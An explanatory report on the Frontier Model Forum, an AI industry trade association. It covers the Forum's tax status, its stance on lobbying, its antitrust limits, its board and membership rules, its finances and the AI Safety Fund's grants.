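# The Frontier Model Forum: legal structure, board and funding

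## What the Forum is and what its legal form allows

The Frontier Model Forum is a US nonprofit trade association for companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the same six firms had seats on the board listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The Forum exists so that these competitors can work together on the safety and security of what they call frontier AI. For membership purposes, it counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

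The Forum has three mandates. The first is to identify best practices and support the development of standards, mostly through short issue briefs and longer technical reports. A May 2025 brief, for example, covered when a model's biological capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The second is to support research, mainly through the AI Safety Fund, a grant fund of about $12 million. The third is to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. In March 2025, the member firms signed an agreement to share information with each other. Most of the Forum's work under these mandates concerns severe risks to the public, such as AI help with biological or chemical weapons and with advanced cyberattacks.

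The legal entity is Frontier Model Forum Inc. Its Form 990, the annual public return in which a US nonprofit reports its finances, directors and policies, is available for the year to June 2024 on Siviq, a website that reproduces data from such filings. In it, the Forum reported that it is a Delaware corporation formed in 2023, with an address in Palo Alto, California, and one class of voting members. Those members are the companies, and each appoints one director. The Forum also reported that it is tax-exempt but not a charity, and it states on its website that its exemption falls under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code.

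### A business league, not a charity

Section 501(c)(6) exempts "business leagues" from income tax, and trade associations are the usual example. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lists the conditions in *Exemption requirements*. Members must share a common business interest, and the league's purpose must be to promote it. Its activities must improve conditions in one or more lines of business rather than provide particular services to individual members. No net earnings may go to private shareholders or individuals, the league may not run an ordinary commercial business, and its members must support it to a meaningful degree. Members can be companies as well as people, since the tax regulation quoted in the IRS's *IRC 501(c)(6)* includes corporations among the "persons" who may form a league.

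The Forum describes its own work differently, as providing "public benefits related to AI safety and security". The two descriptions are compatible. The IRS accepts evidence that a league advances either the conditions of a trade or "the interests of the community", and AI developers plausibly share a business interest in safety, because a disaster caused by one company's model would lead to regulation and distrust of them all. But the exemption rests on the common business interest. Where that interest differs from the public's, section 501(c)(6) does not require the Forum to put the public's first, so its commitment to public benefit is voluntary.

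A 501(c)(3) organisation, by contrast, must pursue charitable, scientific, educational or similar purposes and serve public interests over private ones. In return, its donors may deduct their gifts from taxable income. Payments to a business league do not count as charitable gifts, but a company can normally deduct its dues as a business expense, except for any share that goes to lobbying.

The rules on politics differ even more. A charity may not devote a substantial part of its activities to influencing legislation, and it must stay out of election campaigns. According to the IRS's *Audit Technique Guide* for business leagues, a league may have lobbying as its only activity if the lobbying is relevant to its members' common interest. It may also engage in some political activity without losing its tax exemption.

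The two kinds of organisation differ less on disclosure. Both file a Form 990 that anyone may inspect. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* (2025) extend public access to Form 990-T, a separate tax return, only for 501(c)(3) bodies. A business league that owes tax on its lobbying reports that tax on Form 990-T, so outsiders have to rely on its Form 990.

The IRS also tells its auditors to check that a league's membership is not in practice "only a segment of a line of business". The Forum admits only firms able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which excludes the far larger number of companies that build smaller models or sell products built on other firms' models. It is unclear from the IRS guide whether frontier development is its own line of business or a segment of the AI industry. In the Forum's favour, any firm that meets its criteria can apply, it chose a definition of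 "frontier" wider than the current state of the art, and it publishes its briefs and reports, so non-members can use them.

### The statement that the Forum does not lobby

The Forum states on its website that it "does not engage in lobbying". A business league may lobby as much as it likes for its members' common interest, so the Forum chose this restriction and could drop it without losing its tax status. How much the statement rules out depends on what counts as lobbying.

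The tax definition comes from section 162(e) of the tax code, which stops businesses from deducting lobbying costs. It covers attempts to influence legislation through contact with legislators, their staff or officials who help to draft it. It also covers taking part in election campaigns, and appeals to the general public about elections or legislation. Finally, according to an archived IRS page, it covers direct communication with "a covered executive branch official" to influence their official actions or positions. This term includes only the President and Vice President, White House staff, the top two officers of each other agency in the President's executive office, and cabinet members and their immediate deputies.

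An organisation can therefore tell an ordinary agency what it thinks of a draft guideline without lobbying in the tax sense. The Frontier Model Forum's site lists four public comments to federal bodies between September 2024 and September 2025. Three respond to technical work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards agency in the Commerce Department, or at its AI Safety Institute. They concern guidance and standards, not bills before Congress, and the agency's technical staff are not covered officials. The fourth, from March 2025, answers a request for ideas for the government's AI Action Plan. It is closer to lobbying because the plan was a White House policy document. A written answer to an open request probably still falls outside the definition, but meeting White House staff to press the same points would count as lobbying.

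The Forum's tax return gives some support to the statement. In Schedule C of the return, which associations that collect dues fill in, the Forum answered yes when asked whether it had made only in-house lobbying expenditures of $2,000 or less. JMCO's *Form 990 Article Series 03*, an accounting firm's guide, explains that an organisation may answer yes if it spent no more than that on in-house lobbying, including salaries, and nothing on any other lobbying. So the Forum hired no outside lobbyists that year and put at most a trivial amount of staff time into lobbying, though the answer does not establish that it spent nothing.

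An association that lobbies must normally either tell its members what share of their dues went to lobbying, so that they do not deduct that share, or pay a "proxy tax" on the spending. The IRS exempts associations below the $2,000 threshold from these rules.

The return covers only the year to June 2024, though, when the Forum was barely staffed. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, started in October 2023, and the first other employee started in March 2024. All four listed comments came later. The return therefore provides little evidence of how the Forum has dealt with government since that year.

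Outside tax law, people use the word "lobbying" much more loosely. When the founders announced the Forum, Fortune reported that Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, said it can include any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking (Confino, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*). By that standard, the comments to agencies are lobbying. The Forum's statement therefore looks accurate in the tax sense, but it does not mean that the Forum keeps out of policy.

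### What competitors may agree on

The Forum's nonprofit status and safety mission do not exempt its members from antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. Lawyers call these "naked" restraints. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which compares an agreement's harms and benefits to competition.

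Other kinds of benefits are hard to include in that comparison. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one antitrust expert cited the case as a reason to doubt that agencies can count safety gains as offsetting lost competition at all.

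Much of what the Forum does falls well within these limits. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the March 2025 agreement covers vulnerabilities (such as "jailbreaks", inputs that get round a model's safeguards), threats such as attempts to access a model without authorisation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The categories do not include prices, customers or release dates. A firm that learns of a new jailbreak from a rival can fix its own product and still compete as hard as before. The third category is the most delicate, because rivals who learn that a company's model has reached some dangerous capability may also learn how far along that company is.

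Some legislators evidently think that even this kind of exchange needs firmer protection from antitrust law. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bipartisan bill in July 2026 that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies that share threat information.

An agreement to slow AI development is a different matter. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to coordinate on the pace of development, and wrote that some of the necessary conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company did not intend to wait for one. On September 18, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman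 Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat the talk of a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they object to competitors agreeing to slow down, not to a company deciding to do so on its own. Three of the four defendants are founding members of the Forum, but the Forum itself is not a defendant.

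AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, but the request was poorly received. The Trump administration thinks the companies want protection from smaller rivals, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of firms that seek both regulation and antitrust immunity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

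The experts who answered the Chamber were nearly as reluctant. Hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption. Most often they thought existing law was adequate but wanted guidance from the agencies, for example through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells firms whether it would challenge a plan they have described. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that a standard-setting organisation could deal with AI safety under existing law, which is close to the Forum's first mandate. The Chamber published these answers without names or a count, so they show only a range of opinion. They are consistent with the view of Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, who argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute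 over a waiver suggests. The two federal antitrust agencies last issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, and by July 2026 they were rewriting them, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted.

The Forum therefore runs fairly little legal risk by publishing voluntary practices, paying for research and passing on warnings, but it would run a great deal by agreeing a pact on when to train or release models. The annual report describes many of these lower-risk activities and no such pact. Antitrust law discourages one, as do the members' commercial interests, so its absence cannot be attributed to those interests alone.

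### Which governing documents are public

In their launch announcement on the Frontier Model Forum site, the founders promised to establish a charter and arrangements for governance and funding. Every organisation that files Form 990 must state whether and how it makes its governing documents available to the public. The Forum wrote that it had spent its first year "developing these foundational governing documents and policies", that it had added information on membership, governance and mandate to its website, and that it planned to do more. It thus promised more information about its governance but did not commit to publishing the documents themselves.

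The Frontier Model Forum's website menu in 2026 lists mission, scope, governance, funding and membership, but not a charter, bylaws or certificate of incorporation. The annual report does not reproduce these documents either. Delaware keeps every corporation's certificate on file and sells copies, but certificates are often short and leave the working rules to the bylaws. Bylaws usually set how many votes a decision needs, how members can remove a director or expel another member, and who may change the rules. Without the bylaws, outsiders depend on the Forum's own summaries and a few one-sentence answers in its tax return.

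## Who controls the Forum: members, board and staff

The Forum's bylaws may be private, but its website and tax return show the main line of control. Each member company gets one seat on the board of directors, which the Forum calls its operating board. The board oversees the executive director, who runs the staff. In the return on Siviq, the Forum described the members' right to appoint directors as "exclusive", so no government, university or civil society group can appoint one.

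The Forum also reported that none of its governance decisions needed approval from members or anyone else outside the board. So, at least in that first year, the firms exercised their control through the people they appointed, without voting separately as companies on the board's decisions.

### How a company gets in

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must have a track record on safety and the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also commit to take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

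The Forum's most detailed membership requirements concern safety. A firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it assesses models throughout their lifecycle and that these reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. These conditions concern documents and procedures more than results. An applicant does not have to show, for instance, that its reviews have ever stopped a release.

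The first criterion depends heavily on the 12-month rule in the Frontier Model Forum's definition of a frontier model, which leaves newer rivals out of the comparison. Suppose company A released a model in January 2025 that scores 60 on an agreed set of tests, company B released one in March 2026 that scores 90, and company C released one in October 2026 that scores 75. On December 1, 2026, B's model is not part of the comparison because it has been out for only about nine months. C's model has to beat only those in wide use since December 1, 2025 or earlier. If A's is the best of them, C's model counts as frontier. In March 2027, B's model will have been out for a year, and C's will lose its frontier status.

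A company can therefore be months behind the leader and still qualify. Models that a company keeps for internal use do not raise the threshold, however capable they are, because they are not widely deployed. The definition also leaves some room for judgement. The Forum accepts comparisons based on either ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities, but it does not name the tests or explain what happens when a model does better on some and worse on others.

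A firm also doesn't necessarily need a frontier model of its own to join. The criterion is the ability to "develop or deploy" such models, so a cloud company that serves another developer's model to millions of customers might meet it. But the Forum uses a stricter wording in the introduction to the same page, where it asks for the ability to "develop and deploy" them.

The Forum gives prospective members an email address but does not state who judges their applications. In its tax return, it reported that it had set up criteria and an application process, again without naming the decision-maker. It also wrote that voting members have the exclusive right "to appoint members", but this was in answer to a question about who chooses the directors, so "members" probably means board members. Under either reading, the decision lies with the existing firms or with people who answer to them, so a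 newcomer needs the direct or indirect consent of companies it competes with.

The Forum's membership and governance pages contain no rule for expelling a member. Nor does the Forum state on those pages whether it rechecks a member's safety record after admission, or what would happen if a member withdrew its published guidelines.

The Forum still appears to have the same six members as when Amazon and Meta joined. The news list on its *Publications* page shows no later arrival or departure, and Meserole (2026) named the same six firms to a US House subcommittee on June 4, 2026, in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*. Amazon and Meta's three-year commitment would run until May 2027 if counted from their admission.

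In August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's home page listed only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The page was probably out of date, because it still featured a technical report from April 2025 although newer ones were available. The omission of Amazon and Meta is therefore not evidence that they had left.

### The directors

The Forum's tax return lists its directors but not their employers. The annual report gives the titles of two of them, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft. The Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole* identifies Anna Makanju as OpenAI's Vice President of Global Affairs. Jack Clark, who left the board in October 2023, is a co-founder of Anthropic. If each of the four founding companies had a seat, the remaining director, Nicklas Lundblad, would have held Google's.

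| Firm | Director in the year to June 2024 | Director in December 2025 | Title in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None listed | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Jack Clark, then Michael Sellitto | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Nicklas Lundblad (by elimination) | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
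| Meta | None listed | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Anna Makanju | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Amazon and Meta joined about six weeks before the first financial year ended, which may be why the return lists nobody from either company. By December 2025 both had a director, and Google and OpenAI had replaced theirs. The Forum's governance page named no directors in September 2026, so the annual report remains the most recent list of directors.

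Four of the six directors listed in the Frontier Model Forum's annual report have titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs. Crampton works on responsible AI, which is closer to internal product oversight. Foster's title, as printed, does not specify a function. The report does not identify any of the six as a researcher, an engineer or a head of security. The firms have mostly sent people who deal with governments and the public, although the Forum's publications are largely technical.

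In the return, the Forum reported that each company director worked an average of one hour a week, compared with 40 for Meserole, and that it paid the company directors nothing. One hour is probably a rough guess, but it suggests that the board approves plans and reviews progress while the staff do the daily work. The Forum also reported that it keeps minutes of board meetings and sends directors a "bimonthly update".

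### What "independent" means in the tax return

The Forum reported five voting directors in the year to June 2024 and classed four of them as independent. The IRS uses "independent" much more narrowly than everyday English does, so this does not necessarily mean that a large majority of the board came from outside the industry.

Under the IRS instructions for Form 990, a director's independence depends mainly on what the nonprofit pays the director. An independent director must not have been paid as an officer or employee of the nonprofit or a related organisation, or have received more than $10,000 from them as a contractor. Ordinary fees for serving as a director do not count towards that limit. The director and the director's family must also not have been involved in certain transactions that the nonprofit has to report, such as loans and business deals. A related organisation is, roughly,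 one that controls the nonprofit, is controlled by it, or has the same controller.

Crampton shows how an employee of a member firm can pass the IRS independence test. Microsoft pays her salary and the Forum pays her nothing. Microsoft appoints only one director, so it does not control the Forum by itself. The Forum reported no related organisations and no relevant business deals with its directors or their families. Under the IRS rules, a director also does not lose independence merely by receiving the normal benefits of membership in a business league. The test helps find directors who profit from a nonprofit, but it does not cover the more pressing concern at the Forum, which is that the directors' employers pay for the organisation.

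If the return is accurate, the fifth voting director was Meserole, the executive director. He is the only person marked as a director on the return besides the four company representatives who were still on the board in June 2024. Because the Forum paid him, he could not count as independent, which gives exactly five directors, four of them independent.

That does not fit the Forum's other descriptions of its operating board. The Forum says the board consists of representatives of its member organisations, and its annual report listed only the six company representatives. The bylaws may have given the executive director a seat automatically, in which case the Forum either abolished the seat later or left him off the list. Alternatively, the Forum or its accountants may have marked him as a director by mistake and counted him as one. The public documents do not show which explanation is correct.

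The answer could matter if the six company directors split three against three, because a seventh vote would break the tie. The seventh voter would not be independent of the companies, however, because that person works for a board that the companies appoint.

### The missing advisory board

The founders originally planned to bring in outsiders. In its July 2023 launch announcement, the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board as well as an executive board. It expected to set up the advisory board "over the coming months", with members from a range of backgrounds who would "help guide its strategy and priorities".

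Three months later, the four founding companies repeated their promise of an advisory board, which they again expected within months, in a joint announcement published on OpenAI's site as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). In the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023), published that December, Meserole listed announcing the advisory board among the plans for 2024. Its members would "help shape the FMF's future work and research".

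The advisory board still did not exist in September 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's governance page at that time described "a global advisory board" of leaders from across the field, including academia and civil society, that would inform the Forum's work. This was weaker than the wording 14 months earlier, which had the advisers guiding strategy and priorities.

By September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had removed the sentence about the advisory board from its governance page but kept the one before it, about Meserole and the operating board. The annual report of December 2025 does not mention an advisory board. The Forum's list of news and publications, which goes back to its launch, includes no appointments to one and no notice that the Forum had dropped the plan. The Forum has given no reason for the change in any of these places.

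Outside experts do contribute to particular projects. The annual report describes bimonthly meetings on biological risks of biosafety specialists from inside and outside the member firms. According to the October 2023 announcement, the AI Safety Fund was also going to have an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with experience of making grants. The committee would help the Meridian Institute, the nonprofit that first ran the fund, with grants, whereas the advisory board would have dealt with the priorities of the Forum as a whole.

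The advisory board, which the Forum did not set up, would have had no vote, and the companies could have ignored its advice. But it would have given some named outsiders a regular view of the Forum's plans and the standing to object to them. Without it, only the companies' representatives and the staff who report to them have a formal role in setting the Forum's strategy.

### The executive director and the staff

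The four founding firms jointly announced Meserole's appointment. He came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative and was a fellow in the Foreign Policy programme. His background is in computational social science and interpretable machine learning, or building models whose workings people can understand.

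Much of his earlier work concerned the misuse of technology. According to the Forum's profile of him, he co-led a group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies also founded to work on a shared safety problem. He also organised unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese on AI and national security. The profile lists no earlier job at a member firm, so the founders chose an outsider, though he owes his position to them.

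The annual report names no other staff and does not give their number, but the Forum's late 2025 job advertisement, *Director of Programs*, gives a fairly good picture of what the senior staff do. The Forum sought someone to supervise its research staff and its work on frontier AI frameworks (companies' plans for managing the most severe risks from their models), cybersecurity, model security, and biological, chemical and nuclear risks.

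The director of programs would run workshops with specialists from the member firms and oversee the drafting and revision of the resulting briefs and guidelines. The director would also keep in regular contact with the firms' research teams to help identify new safety practices and gaps. Internal and external specialists would then review the drafts, often in several rounds. The qualities the Forum wanted included skill at "identifying consensus across diverse viewpoints and perspectives".

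The member firms therefore take part in the Forum's work both through their policy people, who sit on the board, and through their technical people, who supply much of the knowledge in the publications. The staff also have some influence, because they organise the discussions and edit the text. The advertisement also asked for someone to help the Forum's leadership shape strategy and priorities. But the staff is small and its job is to find consensus among the members, so it would find it hard to publish something that several of them opposed.

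### Pay decisions and internal policies

In its return, the Forum reported that "independent persons" set Meserole's salary using data on comparable jobs, and that the board documented the process. The answer mostly repeats the wording of the form's question and does not identify the independent persons. The company directors are the likely candidates, since an employee of a member firm can be independent of Meserole and of his pay.

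The Forum also reported having a conflict of interest policy. Every director must sign a statement each year that they have read the policy and will comply with it. "Certain individuals" must also disclose financial interests and family relations that could create a conflict. The Forum said it regularly monitors compliance.

Conflict-of-interest policies usually deal with private gain, such as a director steering a contract to a relative. The typical conflict on the Forum's board arises because each director owes loyalty to the Forum under Delaware law but also works for a company with its own interest in what the Forum recommends. For example, a brief on safeguards could favour a method that one member already uses and another would find expensive. The Forum's summary of its policy does not state whether a director must abstain in such cases. If every director whose employer had a stake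 abstained, few would be left to vote.

The Forum reported that it had no whistleblower policy and no policy on keeping and destroying documents. A whistleblower policy gives employees a way to report misconduct and protects them from retaliation. Tax law requires neither, although the IRS asks every organisation that files the form whether it has them. Their absence mattered little while Meserole was the only employee, but it would be more serious now that the Forum has a larger staff and handles confidential information about weaknesses in its members' models.

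These answers may well be out of date, since the Forum was still writing its policies that year. Siviq has only this first return. The Forum had to answer the same questions about its policies and voting directors in its next return, which covers the year to June 2025 and was due by May 2026 even with the standard extension.

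## Where the money comes from and how it is spent

Almost all of the Forum's own income comes from membership dues. In the tax return on Siviq, the Forum reported revenue of $2,001,096 for the year to June 2024, made up of $2,000,000 in dues, $1,094 in miscellaneous revenue and $2 in investment income. It spent $1,026,420, which left a surplus of $974,676.

In its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum reported operating revenue of $2 million for the same year and $3 million for the year to June 2025. It did not publish a spending total for either year. The second tax return would include a spending total, but it was still missing from Siviq in June 2026.

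### What each firm probably pays

The Forum does not state the size of its fee on its funding or membership pages. Some other AI industry bodies publish theirs. The AI Alliance's trade association charges its top-tier members $75,000 a year, and the AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, charges its top tier $350,000 to $370,000.

The Forum's accounts suggest a higher fee, about $500,000 per firm. The four founding firms were the only members for most of the year to June 2024, and $2 million divided by four is $500,000. Six firms were members all the following year, and $3 million divided by six is also $500,000. The Forum was also owed exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024. The return does not name the debtor, but one firm paying its fee late would explain the amount.

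This is an inference based on the assumptions that all members pay the same and that Amazon and Meta owed nothing for their first few weeks as members, at the end of that financial year. Other combinations fit the same totals, for example if the founders paid $375,000 each in the first year while Amazon and Meta owed $250,000 each. Equal fees of $500,000 are the simplest explanation for all three numbers.

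If the estimate is right, losing one member would have cut revenue by a quarter in the first year, to $1.5 million, and by a sixth in the second, to $2.5 million. The Forum spent only about $1 million in the first year, so it could have absorbed that loss without cuts. Whether it could have done the same in the second year depends on how much it spent. The Forum asks new members for a three-year commitment, which gives it some protection against a sudden departure.

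The Forum also had less cash in reserve than one would expect from its surplus. Of its $1,005,154 in assets in June 2024, almost half was the $500,000 it had not yet received, and another $98,517 was in intangible assets, which can include software and trademarks. It had $403,356 in cash and savings, enough for a little under five months at that year's rate of spending. Its liabilities were only $30,478.

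### The first year's spending

| Item, year to June 2024 | Amount | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Staff costs | $401,888 | 39% |
| Legal fees | $202,278 | 20% |
| Advertising | $165,105 | 16% |
| Other outside services | $77,864 | 8% |
| Travel | $73,882 | 7% |
| Everything else | $105,403 | 10% |

The last row covers office space, computing, accounting, office supplies, depreciation, meetings and subscriptions.

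Legal fees were half as large as staff costs, which is plausible for a new association of competitors that had to write bylaws and policies and probably wanted antitrust advice. The advertising spending is harder to explain. It was about 40 times the $3,953 spent on conferences and meetings, and the return does not describe what the Forum bought. The money may have gone to launch publicity or recruitment.

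The return gives two figures for Meserole's pay. The list of officers and directors shows $88,172, while the spending table shows $288,172 for all officers and directors, of whom only he was paid. The IRS has nonprofits report each person's pay by calendar year, even if their financial year ends in June, so the smaller figure is for 2023, when Meserole worked only from October to December. The larger figure covers the financial year that ended in June 2024. The $200,000 difference would be his pay for the first half of 2024, which suggests a salary of about $400,000 a year.

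The two figures differ only by a leading "2", but the payroll taxes make a typing error unlikely. The Forum reported $28,272 in payroll taxes, which is 7.7% of all salaries if the larger figure is right and about 17% if the smaller one is. US employers normally pay 7.65% on most wages.

The Forum reported that no independent accountant had audited, reviewed or compiled its financial statements. The accounting firm Wegner CPAs prepared the return, and the Forum sent it to the directors for corrections. Those steps can catch mistakes in the return, but they are not an independent check of the records behind it.

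The return also has columns for dividing expenses between programmes, management and fundraising. Business leagues do not have to fill these in, and the Forum did not. The only published split is in the Frontier Model Forum's annual report, which has a chart for each year. The charts appear to show the following:

| Category | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 55% | 61% |
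| Administration | 42% | 35% |
| Development | 3% | 4% |

The Forum used similar headings in its tax return, which helps to interpret them. Programmes covered its best practices, issue briefs and working groups with member firms. Administration covered hiring staff and setting up hiring processes. Development seems to mean raising money and recruiting firms, since the Forum mentioned its membership fees and its new procedure for admitting members under that heading.

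The percentages imply that in its first year the Forum spent roughly $565,000 on programmes, $431,000 on administration and $31,000 on development. The second year's percentages cannot be converted to dollars without a spending total. If the Forum spent all of its $3 million in revenue that year, programmes would have received about $1.8 million, more than three times as much as the year before.

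### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is separate from the Forum's yearly dues and several times larger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put initial commitments to the $12 million fund at over $10 million in October 2023. The money came from the four founding firms and four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype) and Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google). Later lists name Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, instead of Schmidt. Amazon and Meta are not among the donors.

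The Forum has not published how much each donor gave. AllMind's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring* reports one contribution, a $1 million grant from OpenAI's nonprofit. If OpenAI gave nothing else, it supplied at most a tenth of the fund.

None of this money seems to have passed through the Forum's accounts in the first year. The fund began awarding grants in April 2024, but the Forum reported receiving no contributions and paying no grants in its return for the year to June 2024. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at that time, and the calls for proposals carried the name of a related charity, Meridian Prime.

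The donations probably went to Meridian Prime. According to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, the charity used to file only the "postcard" return, which the IRS reserves for very small organisations. Impala, a similar database, lists revenue of $13.1 million in the charity's 2024 filing and an operating budget of $1.9 million. A new fund of $10 million to $12 million would account for most of the increase. But Meridian Prime also had other donors, and neither database's profile connects the revenue to the fund.

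#### Two rounds of grants

The fund awarded $4 million in its first round to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000 each, without an open competition. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes the recipients as "solicited grantees" working on ways to evaluate the capabilities and risks of frontier models. One of them, SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Another, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether models would help someone develop a bacterial weapon.

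The AI Safety Fund opened its second round to applicants in November 2024. Its *RFP* (2024) invited proposals on biosecurity, alongside parallel calls on other subjects. It offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year, and applications closed in January 2025. The Forum announced the results almost eleven months later in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Eleven recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, shared more than $5.2 million, an average of about $473,000 each. Four are universities, and the others are mostly specialist research organisations such as Apollo Research and FAR.AI. Two recipients, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, had received money before.

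#### The Forum takes over

Management of the fund changed between the deadline and the announcement. On May 12, 2025, the Meridian Institute (2025) said it was closing because of a financial crisis, which it blamed on a shrinking pipeline of work and the funding climate for US nonprofits. It planned to finish by the end of September and transfer some of its projects to other organisations. The Forum, which dates Meridian's statement to June, then began to manage the fund directly.

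If the Forum received all the money left after the first round, it received up to $8 million, more than twice its revenue for the year to June 2025. Most of the effect on its accounts should appear in the return for the year to June 2026, which it can file as late as May 2027 with the standard extension. The Forum has not said how much it received or whether it keeps the money separate from its dues.

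The amount still unspent is also uncertain. Subtracting the two rounds from $12 million leaves about $2.8 million, before any administrative costs. But Meserole wrote in the annual report that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million through its partnership with the fund, which is at least several hundred thousand dollars more than the total of the two rounds.

A laboratory study may explain part of the gap. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced that the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, were paying for a large trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. The announcement gives neither the cost nor the source of the Forum's share, but it directs questions to the fund's email address.

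*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, but the difference was not significant. The AI group tended to get further through the individual steps.

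#### Who chooses the grantees

While Meridian was in charge, the AI Safety Fund had at least some formal distance from the companies, although experts from AI companies were due to sit on its advisory committee. The fund's call for proposals described it as "independent of its funders" and said that criticizing them would not disqualify an applicant. It also required applicants to comply with a conflict of interest policy and listed the evaluation criteria, including a project's likely impact, its feasibility and the team's qualifications.

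The Forum has published much less about how selection works now. It attributes the second round to "a rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers or say who made the final decision. Meridian's evaluators had the proposals for almost four months before the closure, so they may have done much of the work. Even so, the Forum says in its annual report that it awarded the grants.

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists only these two rounds. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks, but the page does not mention an advisory committee or explain who will choose the projects. A notice about the transfer, found in an unofficial copy of the fund's old website, presents the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage in aligning research spending with new safety priorities.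 Whoever reviews the proposals, the Forum is now responsible for the fund. Its member firms appoint its board, and some of the fund's donors have no seat on it.

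## How control and funding affect the Forum's agenda and independence

The members can clearly steer the Forum, since they appoint its company directors and pay its dues, and no outside advisory board oversees them. It is harder to establish whether they do so. The Forum's list of publications contains no board minutes, early drafts or rejected proposals, and no public document describes a member blocking or rewriting a particular piece of work. The most direct evidence is what the Forum and its members say about who contributes to its publications.

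The companies' influence might also show in the Forum's work, but that evidence is ambiguous. An institute with no ties to industry might also study biological weapons, and rival companies might recommend a safeguard simply because it works. The Forum's work is more telling on questions where the companies' interests and the public's could differ, such as how much a developer should disclose about its models or whether testing should be compulsory.

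### How the stated agenda narrowed

The founders had broad plans for the Frontier Model Forum when they announced it in July 2023. It was meant for discussion and action on "AI safety and responsibility", and it offered to support international work that included the social impact of AI. The founders also wanted to support AI applications that address society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer, which had little to do with the risks of AI.

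By September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum had narrowed the focus stated on its website to "the risks to public safety and critical infrastructure posed by advanced AI systems". It no longer listed beneficial applications as an aim and mentioned them only as a reason for the safety work, which would allow advanced models to "meet society's most pressing needs".

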